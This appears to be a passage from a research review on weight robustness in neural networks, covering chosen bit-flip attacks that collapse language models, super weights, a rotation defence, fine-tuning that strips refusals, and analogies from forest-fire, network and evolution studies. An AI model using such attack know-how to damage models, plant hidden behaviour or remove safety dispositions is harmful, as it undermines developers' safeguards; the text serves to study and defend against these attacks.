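Liu and Chen replayed the flips from some of the catastrophic trials one at a time and found that a single flip could cause the collapse. In Qwen2.5-7B, one flip raised the perplexity from 6 to 428,000. The flips they traced affected weights that multiply unusually large activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next. In OPT-125M, one activation reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight changes the layer's output by the error times the activation, so the same flip changes the output about 30 times as much at that activation as at one of 0.2.

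If single flips caused all of these failures, the failure rate gives a rough count of the dangerous bits. With K such bits, the chance of hitting at least one in a trial is about 0.0003 × K, as long as that product is small. For Qwen2.5-7B, a failure rate of 3.4% implies about 115 dangerous bits out of about 52 billion. A single random flip has about a two-in-a-billion chance of hitting one of them, but an attacker who can search for them needs to find only one.

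Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single "super weight" can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to guessing. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary for general readers, links these weights to "super activations". Super weights produce outlier activations, whereas the flips that Liu and Chen traced changed weights that multiply such activations.

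Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. Setting the super weights of OLMo-7B to zero raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024. In all 1,000 text samples they tried on the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes, so these weights matter regardless of the input. But removing the largest weights from five other models had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or they may have some that a search by size doesn't find.

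These findings explain why random bit errors can have uneven results. Gaussian noise is spread over all directions, so its effect on the loss should vary little from one draw to the next. A bit flip puts the whole change into one weight. If the loss is very sharp along a few individual weights, almost every flip is harmless but a rare one is disastrous, and twenty trials could easily miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred.

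### Does tolerance of random errors protect against chosen ones?

Stutz and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks against chosen flips. The table shows the share of images each network got wrong in the worst of 80 attack runs. Random guessing would get 90% wrong. The last two rows are alternatives, and both include clipping.

| Protection | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
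| Improved quantisation only | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Weight clipping | 20.5% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Training with random errors | 14.7% | 33.9% | 80.4% |
| Training with chosen errors | 15.2% | 26.2% | 77.4% |

Training with random bit errors also protected the network against chosen bit flips. At 160 flips, it protected the network about as well as training with chosen errors. Stutz and colleagues found this surprising because training an image classifier with random noise in its inputs usually gives little protection against chosen alterations to them.

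The random errors far outnumbered the chosen flips. The random training used an error rate of 2%, which flips about 880,000 bits at a time, including 110,000 top bits. The network needs thousands of random errors in training for each chosen flip it can withstand. If step sizes were equal across layers, the random errors would also move the weights about 30 times as far as 160 flips of top bits. Tolerance of random errors can therefore carry over to chosen ones, but only when the random errors are much larger.

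The protection was weaker on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. With no bits flipped, the network trained with clipping alone got 37.4% of the images wrong, and adding random bit errors during training raised this to 42.3%. After 80 chosen flips, the network trained with clipping alone got 54.5% wrong, and the one also trained with random bit errors got 58.1% wrong.

Even the CIFAR-10 figures hold only for the attacks that Stutz and colleagues tried. With Rakin and colleagues' method, 320 flips raised the clipped network's error to only 25.0%, but Stutz and colleagues' own method raised it to 60.8%. Another defence, which stored each weight as a single bit, at first appeared to withstand 541 chosen flips, but a later attack broke it with 35.

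The defence in *Rotated Robustness* starts from the link between dangerous flips and large activations. Liu and Chen rotate the activations and the weights of a layer in matching ways. If X stands for the activations, W for the weights and Q for a rotation, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

so the layer's output is the same apart from rounding. The stored weights are now QᵀW, and a large activation is spread over many channels. With full mixing over 4,096 channels, each receives only 1/64 of it, and a flipped bit can no longer multiply the whole activation.

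Rotation makes the damage more even without necessarily reducing the average. It leaves the sum of the squared activations unchanged, so a weight error of a given size at a random position causes the same expected squared error in the layer's output as before. But it removes the rare positions where the output error is enormous. Liu and Chen ran 1,000 random trials on each of four models, and the highest perplexity they saw was 15.5.

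The defence also helped against chosen flips. Between 2 and 18 flips raised the perplexity of each of eight undefended models above 100. With the defence, six of the models stayed below that level after 100 flips, and the other two exceeded it after 79 and 99 flips. The attack searched for new bits in the rotated weights, so it was a harder test than replaying flips that had worked before the rotation. Liu and Chen calculated that recreating three of the original one-bit failures would take between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes, although a different attack might need fewer.

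Both tests covered only the eight-bit weights in the model's main matrices. A deployed model also stores other numbers, such as the scaling factors in its normalisation layers, and this defence doesn't protect them. When Guo and colleagues attacked an undefended Gemma3-12B by changing only eight-bit weights, they needed five flips to reduce its exam score to 4%. When they could also change the numbers stored at higher precision, one flip reduced it to zero.

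### Where the comparison with fine-tuning ends

Fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, but it can move the model a shorter total distance than a bit flip that makes a large change to one weight. A flip that turns a weight of 0.5 into −0.5 moves the weights by one unit, about 14 times the distance that Chen and colleagues measured for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples.

Most chosen flips damage a model's abilities broadly, whereas fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and leave it otherwise working well. The flips that Guo and colleagues found using the exam, for example, also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics and sentiment tests to zero. Liu and Chen cite exceptions, in which attackers use bit flips to plant a hidden behaviour or to change which tools an AI agent calls.

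Rotation does nothing to stop fine-tuning. It changes which combination of weights each stored number represents, but the loss has the same curvatures as before. In exact arithmetic, plain gradient descent on the rotated weights changes the model's outputs in the same way as it would without the rotation. A defence that spreads sensitivity over many weights protects against someone who can change only a few of them, but not against someone who fine-tunes the model and can change all of them together.

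The weights that matter most to a model are also poor targets for training. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on school science questions, 60.7% of which it already answered correctly. When they trained only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights, accuracy fell to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix, reached about 67%.

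In this experiment, LoRA changed only the attention layers, not the matrices that contain most of the super weights. Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether the LoRA update also depended on a small number of weights. They froze the 1,000 positions where it had changed the weights most and trained again, but accuracy stayed within a tenth of a percentage point. Locking a model's most important weights would therefore protect it from some bit flips, but fine-tuning could still change the model's behaviour by updating the other weights.

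## Is weakness to targeted change the price of tolerating random change?

Stutz and colleagues trained image classifiers to tolerate hundreds of thousands of random bit errors, but 640 deliberately chosen errors made them misclassify about 80% of images. According to one theory of complex systems, optimising a system to withstand one kind of disturbance makes it fragile to others. If the theory applied to neural networks, training a model to tolerate random noise would make it easier to change on purpose.

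### Forests designed for a known hazard

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle developed this theory between 1999 and 2002 and named it highly optimized tolerance. Their standard example, from *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), is a forest on a square grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and some squares are more likely to be hit than others. If it hits a tree, that tree and every tree connected to it burn. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold trees afterwards.

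In a randomly planted forest, adding trees raises the yield only up to a critical density. Above that density, most trees belong to one connected cluster, and a single spark can burn them all. Carlson and Doyle instead started with an empty grid of 32 by 32 squares and added one tree at a time, always on the square that gave the highest expected yield. The yield rose above 0.9 at densities where a random forest would mostly burn. The trees formed compact patches separated by firebreaks of empty squares, with smaller patches where sparks were more common.

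Carlson and Doyle claim that optimised systems share four features. They perform well under the hazards their designers expected, but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. They have specialised structures that almost never arise by chance. The sizes of their failures follow a power law, so very large failures are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Carlson and Doyle consider the power law the least important of the four.

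A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch, whereas one extra tree in a random forest hardly matters. A forest designed for a bell-shaped pattern of sparks is also vulnerable if the sparks land evenly instead, and large fires then become more common than small ones. Both failures can happen without an adversary, so the theory distinguishes expected disturbances from unexpected ones, rather than random disturbances from deliberately chosen ones.

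*Complexity and robustness* (2002), also by Carlson and Doyle, claims that this structure and this mixture of robustness and fragility are "inevitably intertwined". *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) argues more cautiously that complexity arises mainly to create robustness and can then cause new fragility.

### Dividing a limited amount of protection

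Manning, Carlson and Doyle describe a simpler model, without the grid, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. A designer divides a fixed amount of protection among several possible events, and more protection against an event reduces the damage it does.

Suppose that three sites are hit with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The loss at a site is 1/r, where r is its share of the protection, and the shares add up to 1. The expected loss is

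0.9/r₁ + 0.09/r₂ + 0.01/r₃.

Adding a little protection to a site reduces the expected loss there by p/r² per unit, where p is the probability of a hit at the site and r is its share of the protection. At the optimum this rate must be the same at every site, since otherwise moving protection from one site to another would reduce the total loss. Each share is therefore proportional to √p, so hit probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 give shares of about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The expected loss is then (√0.9 + √0.09 + √0.01)², or about 1.82, compared with 3 for equal shares.

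An adversary who can choose the site will pick the third, where the optimised design's loss is about 13.5. With equal shares, the adversary can cause a loss of only 3. The optimised design also does badly without an adversary if all three sites become equally likely. Its expected loss then rises to about 6.5, more than twice that of equal shares.

The same calculation produces the power law. The loss at a site is proportional to 1/√p. The first site is 90 times as likely to be hit as the third, so the third loses about 9.5 times as much. The probability of an event is therefore proportional to 1/loss². With enough different events, the chance of losing at least a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount, even if the hazard itself doesn't follow a power law.

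Real data support the theory only moderately. The two-dimensional forest model predicts that the chance of a fire of at least size s falls as s^(−3/2), but for real fires it falls roughly as s^(−1/2). Manning and colleagues get the measured exponent from the simpler model, in which protection is scarce. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) plots data on earthquakes, solar flares, wildfires and file sizes, none of which follow a power law over their whole range.

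### Fragility depends on the objective

The weak third site is a consequence of minimising the average loss. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) gave the forest's designer a different aim in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, their designer maximises the average of

(1 − s)^α / α

instead of the average yield. With α = 1 the two aims are the same. Lower values of α give more weight to large fires, and below zero the loss of the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

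On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the ordinary design had a mean yield of 0.904, while the cautious designs had mean yields of 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. Despite this small loss of yield, the cautious designs made large fires much rarer and ruled out the loss of the entire forest. Newman and colleagues conjecture that such designs would also cope better with gaps in firebreaks and changes in the sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. They warn that caution could reduce yield more in other models.

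In the example with three sites, the cost is small as well.

| What the designer minimises | Shares of protection | Expected loss | Loss if an adversary picks the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.70, 0.22, 0.07 | 1.82 | 13.5 |
| Expected squared loss | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 | 1.92 | 7.6 |
| Expected loss, with no site losing more than 5 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 2.00 | 5 |
| Largest loss | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 3 |

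Accepting a 10% higher expected loss reduces the adversary's best result from 13.5 to 5. A trade-off remains because no division of the protection achieves both 1.82 and 3. But the extreme fragility comes from an objective that gives almost no weight to unlikely sites.

### Hubs, onions and the Internet

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared the effects of random and targeted damage on two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had few links while a few hubs had very many.

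Albert and colleagues found that removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random didn't change the average distance between the remaining nodes, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the more even network, it made little difference which nodes they removed, and the network broke up after losing about 28% of them. The scale-free network broke up after losing the best-connected 18%. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random had no effect on the average distance, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. They concluded that scale-free networks tolerate errors at the expense of their ability to survive attacks.

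The comparison shows that hubs can help against random failures and hurt against attacks, but not that this trade-off is unavoidable. *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks* (2011) describes a way to make a network harder to break up by attacking its hubs, without changing how many links each node has. A program repeatedly swaps the ends of two randomly chosen links and keeps each swap that helps. After many swaps, the network resembles an onion, with a core of hubs inside rings of less connected nodes.

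In *Robustness of onion-like correlated networks against targeted attacks*, Tanizawa, Havlin and Stanley (2011) explain why this works. Deleting a hub removes a link from each of its neighbours. If those neighbours are mostly other hubs, the rest of the network stays largely intact. Their calculations show that this wiring makes scale-free networks much less vulnerable to attack and only slightly less tolerant of random failures.

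These networks are robust to the attack they were designed to resist. Zeng and Liu (2012) found in *Enhancing network robustness for malicious attacks* that protecting a network against the loss of nodes doesn't necessarily protect it against the loss of links. When they optimised for both kinds of robustness, both improved. *Onion structure and network robustness* (2011) reports that, in preliminary simulations, onion networks became more vulnerable to both failures and attacks when they depended on one another.

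In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) object that the real network of routers has no vulnerable hubs at its centre. Routers have limited capacity, so a central router that carries fast traffic can't also have a great many links. Routers with many links belong at the edges, where they connect slow local users. Albert and colleagues had mapped the links between the larger networks that make up the Internet, so the two groups were partly describing different things.

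Doyle and colleagues built small networks with identical numbers of links per node but different wiring, to show that counting links isn't enough. One had its hubs in the centre. Another, modelled on an American academic network, had them at the edges and could carry about 118 times as much traffic. It also withstood the removal of its most important routers, and after heavy damage it still carried more traffic than the undamaged network with central hubs.

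However, rewiring random pairs of links soon ruined the better network's performance, even though it tolerated targeted removals. The kind of change therefore mattered more than whether it was targeted.

Doyle and colleagues still consider the Internet fragile because it copes badly with parts that keep working but misbehave, as when worms or floods of hostile traffic exploit the mechanisms that make it robust. It copes well with parts that stop working, whether by accident or under attack. Fine-tuning a chat model to drop its refusals is more like a part misbehaving than a part being lost, since the rest of the model continues to work.

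### What the theory implies for weight noise

Training would create this trade-off in a neural network only if it improved tolerance of random changes at the expense of tolerance of chosen ones. Ordinary training doesn't aim for tolerance of weight noise, although the randomness of small batches may favour it. When developers deliberately add Gaussian noise to the weights, the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. This corresponds to equal probabilities in the example with three sites. The best shares are then equal, and equal shares are also the best defence against an adversary. Similarly, in Carlson and Doyle's forest, sparks that land evenly lead to patches of equal size.

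A conflict can return if some directions are harder to protect than others. Suppose the three sites are equally likely, but the loss is 100/r at the first and 1/r at the other two. Minimising the average loss gives an average of 48 and a largest loss of 120. The best defence against an adversary gives a loss of 102 at every site. The theory therefore allows a trade-off under Gaussian noise but doesn't require a severe one. Its size depends on how unequal the directions are.

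Nor does a large gap between random and chosen damage prove that one tolerance has been exchanged for the other. Take n copies of the two-weight network, with every weight equal to 1, run them side by side and average their outputs. A small weight change whose length is a fraction ρ of the length of the whole weight vector raises the loss by about

- ρ²/n on average, if its direction is random;
- 2ρ², if its direction is the worst possible.

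At ρ = 0.1, a single copy loses 0.01 on average and 0.02 in the worst case. With 100 copies, the average loss falls to 0.0001 and the worst-case loss stays at 0.02. The ratio of worst-case to average loss grows from 2 to 200, but a targeted change does no more damage than before. Redundancy reduces only the average loss, because random errors in different copies mostly cancel, but an attacker can push all the copies in the same direction.

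If the change has a fixed absolute length, redundancy helps against the attacker too. The weight vector of the 100 copies is ten times as long as that of one copy, so the same change is a tenth as large relative to the weights and does a hundredth of the damage in the worst case.

### Evidence from networks trained to tolerate errors

Stutz and colleagues test the trade-off directly in experiments with bit errors, and conclude that tolerance of random errors and tolerance of chosen ones are well aligned. The clearest example is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. When it was trained with weight clipping alone, 80 chosen bit flips caused it to misclassify 85.1% of the digits. Adding random bit errors during training, at a rate of 20%, reduced this to 10.1%. The error rate without any flips was almost the same, at 0.39% compared with 0.38% for clipping alone.

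Training on chosen errors protected the digit network even better. After 240 chosen flips, it misread 31.2% of the digits, compared with 81.2% for the network trained on random errors. Without flips, the network trained on chosen errors misread 0.36%, so the added protection did not reduce accuracy in this case.

A network's design can also raise or lower both kinds of tolerance together. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales intermediate values using averages over a group of images. Stutz and colleagues found that these networks tolerated random bit errors less well than networks that rescale each image separately, and were also easier to attack. In a clipped CIFAR-10 network, 160 bit flips chosen with Rakin and colleagues' method raised the error to 89.5% with batch normalisation, compared with 14.8% without it.

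Results on the harder TinyImageNet photographs are mixed. The network trained with random errors did worse than the clipped network after 80 chosen flips but better after 160, when it got 76.7% of the images wrong compared with 82.9%. Random errors made this network harder to train and less accurate before any flips, which could explain its poor result at 80 flips without a trade-off between tolerating random changes and tolerating targeted ones.

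A trade-off does appear between tolerating errors in the weights and tolerating errors in the input. When Stutz and colleagues clipped the weights of a CIFAR-10 network more tightly, its error with 1% of the weight bits flipped fell from 7.0% to 6.7%, but its error with 0.5% of the input image bits flipped rose from 22.8% to 26.5%. This fits Carlson and Doyle's division between expected and unexpected disturbances, because both kinds of bit flip were random and the clipping was meant to protect against only one of them.

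Training against several kinds of error at once reduced this weakness but made the network less accurate. A network trained only with weight errors got 4.6% of undamaged images wrong, and 22.4% when the images contained errors. Adding image errors to the training reduced the error rate on damaged images to 9.1% but raised it on undamaged images to 5.5%. When Stutz and colleagues also corrupted the network's intermediate values during training, it got 9.2% of undamaged images wrong. Weight errors at a rate of 1% added about two percentage points to the error in each case, so the broader training left the network about as tolerant of weight errors as before.

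The method that Bansal and colleagues used to protect watermarks gives a mathematical reason why tolerance of random change and tolerance of targeted change can improve together. Suppose we make many copies of a network, add random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights of each, and rank the copies by their accuracy on the marked images. After any weight change shorter than ε, the median accuracy of the noisy copies is at least as high as the accuracy at percentile Φ(−ε/σ) before the change. For a change of length σ, this is roughly the 16th percentile, so training that improves the worst sixth of the noisy copies raises the guaranteed accuracy against every change of that length, including hostile ones. The guarantee covers only noisy copies and, in large models, only very short changes, but within that range greater tolerance of noise can't reduce the protection.

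Liu and Chen's rotation of a language model's weights resembles the onion design for hubs because it protects against deliberately chosen bit flips without reducing average tolerance. But like most of the experiments on bit errors, it concerns attacks that wreck a model's accuracy. Resisting those attacks is easier than preserving one disposition while someone retrains the model.

### Is a total amount of robustness conserved?

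A stronger claim is that a system has a fixed amount of robustness, so protecting one part always exposes another. Control engineering has a law of this kind, Bode's sensitivity integral. For a large class of feedback systems, the logarithm of the system's sensitivity to disturbances sums to zero over all frequencies. A controller that suppresses slow disturbances must therefore amplify some faster ones.

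In the example with three sites, the conservation comes from assuming that the shares add up to 1 and that each loss is 1/r, so the reciprocals of the losses must also add up to 1. A designer with twice as much protection could halve every loss, and one who had left some protection unused could reduce every loss by using it.

Curvature in weight space has no such fixed total. In the network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, the curvatures add up to w₁² + w₂² when the output is correct (w₁w₂ = 1). Rescaling the weights can raise this sum without changing any output, but can't bring it below 2. Averaging the outputs of 100 copies lowers that minimum to 0.02. Only one direction in this network has any curvature when the output is correct, so average-case and worst-case sharpness rise and fall together.

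There may still be a limit on how robust a network can be without losing performance. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports such a limit for networks whose nodes influence one another linearly. Large networks of this kind can't be both highly robust to changes in their weights and highly efficient at responding to signals. Trained neural networks are not linear, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. However, there was a similar trade-off with Bansal and colleagues' watermark, which reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

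## Does a trait that tolerates random mutation also resist selection?

Mutations arise regardless of their effects, but selection keeps only those that help an organism reproduce. Evolution can therefore push a trait in a particular direction even though each mutation is random. Suppose a trait survives 99.9% of mutations, and one organism in a population of a million has one of the rare mutations that alter it. If that organism and its descendants leave 10% more offspring than the others, and chance doesn't wipe them out early, they will make up half the population after about 145 generations.

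A trait's robustness to mutation affects how often organisms with an altered trait appear, but whether they spread depends on the environment. The "survival of the flattest" experiment didn't test how robustness and the environment interact.

### How robustness can speed up change

Robustness should slow evolution, since it leaves fewer altered organisms for selection to act on. But a robust population can also accumulate mutations that have no effect yet, and these may make new traits easier to evolve. Wagner (*Robustness and evolvability*, 2008) found support for both arguments in simulated RNA, a molecule whose sequence determines the shape it folds into. Each of his sequences had 30 units of four kinds, so 90 other sequences were one mutation away.

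Robustness limits change for a single sequence. Across 75,000 sequences, those with more neighbours of the same shape had fewer new shapes among their 90 neighbours (correlation −0.64).

For a shape, the relationship is reversed. Many sequences fold into each common shape, so a population can drift from one sequence to another without changing shape, and different sequences usually have different new shapes nearby. Across 25,000 shapes, the more robust ones had more new shapes within reach, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation arises because Wagner multiplied the number of new shapes by how common the original shape was, and common shapes tend to be more robust.

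His simulations of evolving populations don't have this problem. Each population started as 500 identical sequences, and every sequence mutated once per generation. Selection removed any sequence that lost the original shape. After ten generations, populations with a robust shape could reach an average of 2,118 new shapes with one mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a less robust shape. The robust populations lost fewer members to harmful mutations, so they became more diverse. Across 4,000 other shapes, the link was weaker, with a correlation of 0.27 between how common a shape was and how many new shapes its population could reach.

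Wagner also tested whether a robust starting point makes it harder to reach a shape chosen in advance. He mutated a sequence at random and kept each mutation unless it took the molecule further from the target shape. Across 37,000 pairs of starting and target shapes, the robustness of the starting sequence was almost uncorrelated with the number of steps needed (0.01). A search typically passed through 63 other shapes, so the properties of the first one soon stopped mattering. Rare target shapes took longer to reach, wherever the search began.

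### When robustness helps and when it hinders

In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) worked out a condition under which robustness speeds up adaptation. In their model, a mutation has no visible effect with probability q, which measures robustness. Otherwise it changes the organism's trait to one of the K alternatives its genome can reach, out of P in total. A mutation with no visible effect still gives the organism a new set of K alternatives.

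Suppose the environment changes so that one of the P alternatives becomes the best. Only organisms that have this alternative within reach can produce it by a single mutation. Robustness affects the waiting time in two opposite ways:

- mutations without visible effect create such organisms at a rate proportional to qK/P;
- each of these organisms then produces the new trait at a rate proportional to (1 − q)/K.

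More robustness raises the first rate and lowers the second. If K equals P, every organism already has the best alternative within reach, so the first rate no longer matters and robustness always slows adaptation. If K is much smaller than P, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness.

With K = 5 and P = 100, for example, a given genome has a 5% chance of having the best alternative within reach, and so does a population whose members all share that genome. A population with 40 unrelated genomes has an 87% chance that at least one of them does. Too much robustness is still a disadvantage, because a population can't adapt if no mutation ever changes the trait.

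The condition seems realistic for RNA. Draghi and colleagues estimated that a sequence of 40 units can reach about 19 new shapes, out of more than 60,000. They also found that larger populations and higher mutation rates make robustness more likely to slow adaptation.

### Stable proteins and new functions

In *Protein stability promotes evolvability* (2006), Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues compared an ordinary and a stabilised version of an enzyme. The two differed at eight of 464 positions and had almost the same activity on every substance tested. But ten minutes of heating unfolded half of the ordinary version at 47°C, while the stabilised version reached that point at 62°C. Most mutations make a protein less stable, so a more stable protein can absorb more of them before it stops folding properly.

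The researchers introduced random mutations into both versions, about 4.5 per gene. Of 522 mutants of each version, 61% of those from the stable enzyme still folded well, compared with 33% of those from the ordinary one. They then searched for mutants with new or improved activity on five substances, running 8,160 tests for each version. The stable enzyme produced 13 improved mutants and the ordinary one produced four. These numbers are small, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time if both versions were equally likely to produce improvements.

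One of the mutations shows how stability helped. Neither version of the enzyme acted on the drug naproxen, which carries a negative charge and probably can't enter the enzyme's binding pocket. Replacing one amino acid in the pocket with a positively charged one let the stable enzyme act on naproxen, but lowered its heat tolerance by 8°C. The same replacement in the ordinary enzyme produced only misfolded, inactive protein.

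The stable enzyme's fold tolerated random mutation, and this tolerance made it easier to select for a new function. A test of whether the fold survives mutation would have correctly rated this enzyme as more robust, even though its function was easier to change.

### Viruses under heat

McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008), in *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, tested the idea on φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. They began with strains that had evolved for 300 generations. Some strains had usually evolved with one virus in each bacterium, and others with two or three, so a working protein from one virus could make up for a faulty gene in another. Sharing a bacterium weakened selection for viruses that could tolerate mutations on their own, and the strains that had shared became less able to tolerate mutations.

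McBride and colleagues chose 12 robust and 12 brittle strains. In an earlier experiment, random mutations had lowered the average growth of the robust strains by about 11%, compared with 32% for the brittle ones. This difference wasn't statistically significant among the 24 strains, although it was clear in the larger collection of 60 they came from.

The new challenge was five minutes at 45°C. At the start, about 15% of the robust viruses and 13% of the brittle ones survived it. The researchers repeated the heat shock every fifth generation for 50 generations. Survival improved significantly more in the robust lineages (P = 0.016). In a control experiment without the heat, the two groups didn't differ in how their heat tolerance changed.

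In *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014) later applied the same heat shock to whole populations. The robust populations again adapted faster and ended up more tolerant of heat. A mutation in the gene for a protein that breaks open the host cell accounted for the tolerance.

Other virus experiments have not always found that robustness speeds up adaptation. Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, found a more limited result, a long-term benefit for self-copying programs in simple environments. Draghi and colleagues' model could explain why the findings vary. If adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness, an experiment that compares only two levels may find that the more robust group adapts faster, slower or equally fast, depending on which levels it compares.

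None of these virus or protein experiments selected directly against the trait whose robustness the researchers had measured. Bloom and colleagues measured the robustness of a protein's fold and selected for activity on new substances. McBride and colleagues measured the robustness of growth and selected for survival in heat. Wagner's search with simulated RNA comes closer to the question of whether a disposition can be removed, because it replaced the robust shape itself. Robustness neither helped nor hindered the search.

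### Selection among noisy copies of a network

In biology, the advantage of robustness depends on a population having had time to accumulate hidden variation. A trained network is a single set of weights, so it has no such variation. But anyone with access to the weights can create a population by adding different random noise to many copies.

Lehman and colleagues used evolution strategies to train robot controllers that tolerated random weight noise. They tested the controllers only with random noise, not by retraining them to do something else, so their result doesn't show that the learned behaviour would resist a directed update. The training method gives some reason to doubt that it would, because evolution strategies change a network's behaviour by selecting among noisy copies.

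A single round of selection can also change a language model considerably. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola took Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and made 500 copies of each, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight. They compared the copies with the original model on Countdown puzzles and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of copies that scored at least as well as the original.

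| Test | 0.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

The largest model's figures are less remarkable than they look, because about half of its copies would match or beat the original by luck if noise left its ability unchanged and only altered which questions it answered correctly. The comparison mainly shows that the small model was much easier to damage. But Gan and Isola also found that the share of copies that clearly improved, for example by gaining 5% in accuracy, rose with model size.

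The effect of selection is easier to see on new questions. Gan and Isola made 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scored them on 200 training problems, kept the best 50 and took a majority vote among their answers. Voting alone can raise accuracy, so the next table also shows a vote among repeated answers from the unchanged model. All figures are accuracy on Countdown.

| Model | Unchanged | Unchanged, with voting | Selected copies, with voting |
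|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.7% | 30.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 12.8% | 58.4% |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 64.8% | 66.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10.8% | 25.6% | 63.6% |

In most of these models, voting explains only a small part of the gain. Most of it came from selecting among random changes, without using any gradient.

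Some of the improvement came from formatting. Gan and Isola examined the three-billion-weight Qwen model's answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems. The selected copies newly solved 12.3% of the problems. On another 19.0%, the original model had already found the right number, but the checking program had rejected its format.

This matters a great deal for whether random noise can improve a model's reasoning. It matters less for dispositions, because how a model habitually presents its answers is a disposition, and selection among noisy copies changed it.

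### Why a flat average can hide steep slopes

The selected copies were specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies of each model on seven tasks, including programming, chemistry and putting a story's sentences in order, and ranked the copies on each task. The rankings agreed less across tasks for larger models, and the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

They argue that this fits with earlier findings that training leads to flat minima. The pretraining loss averages over many tasks, so improvements on some can cancel declines on others. For example, a model might have one weight x and two tasks, with losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)². The average loss is x² + 1, with its minimum at x = 0. Moving the weight from 0 to 0.1 raises the average loss by only 0.01, but it lowers the first task's loss by 0.19 and raises the second's by 0.21. The average loss is nearly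 flat close to its minimum, even though both tasks' losses are steep there.

A small experiment in *Neural Thickets* supports this account. Gan and Isola trained simple networks to continue curves, then made copies with noise added to the weights and looked for ones that continued a straight line well. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, its noisy copies continued the line in many different ways, some better than the original. A network trained only on straight lines already did nearly as well as possible, and noise couldn't improve it. Gan and Isola don't claim to know whether variety in the training data has the same effect in large language models.

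This makes noise tolerance weaker evidence that a model's dispositions are robust. Even if noise hardly changes a model's average performance, or its score on a particular test, the model may have a steep slope on some other measure, which further training could follow. A developer who concludes from such results that the model sits in a flat region may therefore be wrong.

A rough calculation shows that selection depends on only a small part of the random movement. Suppose a task score rises in proportion to how far the weights move in one particular direction. If the noise in each weight has standard deviation σ, the model's movement in that direction also has standard deviation σ. The best of 5,000 copies would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. With σ = 0.003, the largest value that Gan and Isola used when selecting copies, that is a movement of 0.011 units, while the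 whole noise vector in a model with three billion weights is about 164 units long.

Testing more copies helps only a little, since the best of 300 would already be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. Repeated rounds of selection can go much further, because each round starts from the results of the last.

### A replication with other behaviours

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the search on 18 language models. For GSM8K, they usually made 300 noisy copies at each of six noise levels, chose the best 20 on one set of problems and retested those on another. They counted a copy as an expert if it scored at least ten percentage points higher than the original model on the second set and still gave fluent answers.

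They found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the retested copies qualified as experts. The share was 87% for the three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, but no more than 3% for ten of the 18.

The results don't follow model size closely. Only 12% of the retested copies of Qwen3.6-27B qualified, a far lower share than for the much smaller Qwen2.5 model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trend in *Neural Thickets*, since a model that already solves most of the problems has less room to gain ten points.

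Gröger and colleagues then searched for experts in nine other behaviours, including answering in French, writing like a pirate, using bullet points, repeating the input and applying a letter cipher. Across 18 models, they found experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. All 12 involved using bullet points, repeating the input, or repeating it under a certain condition.

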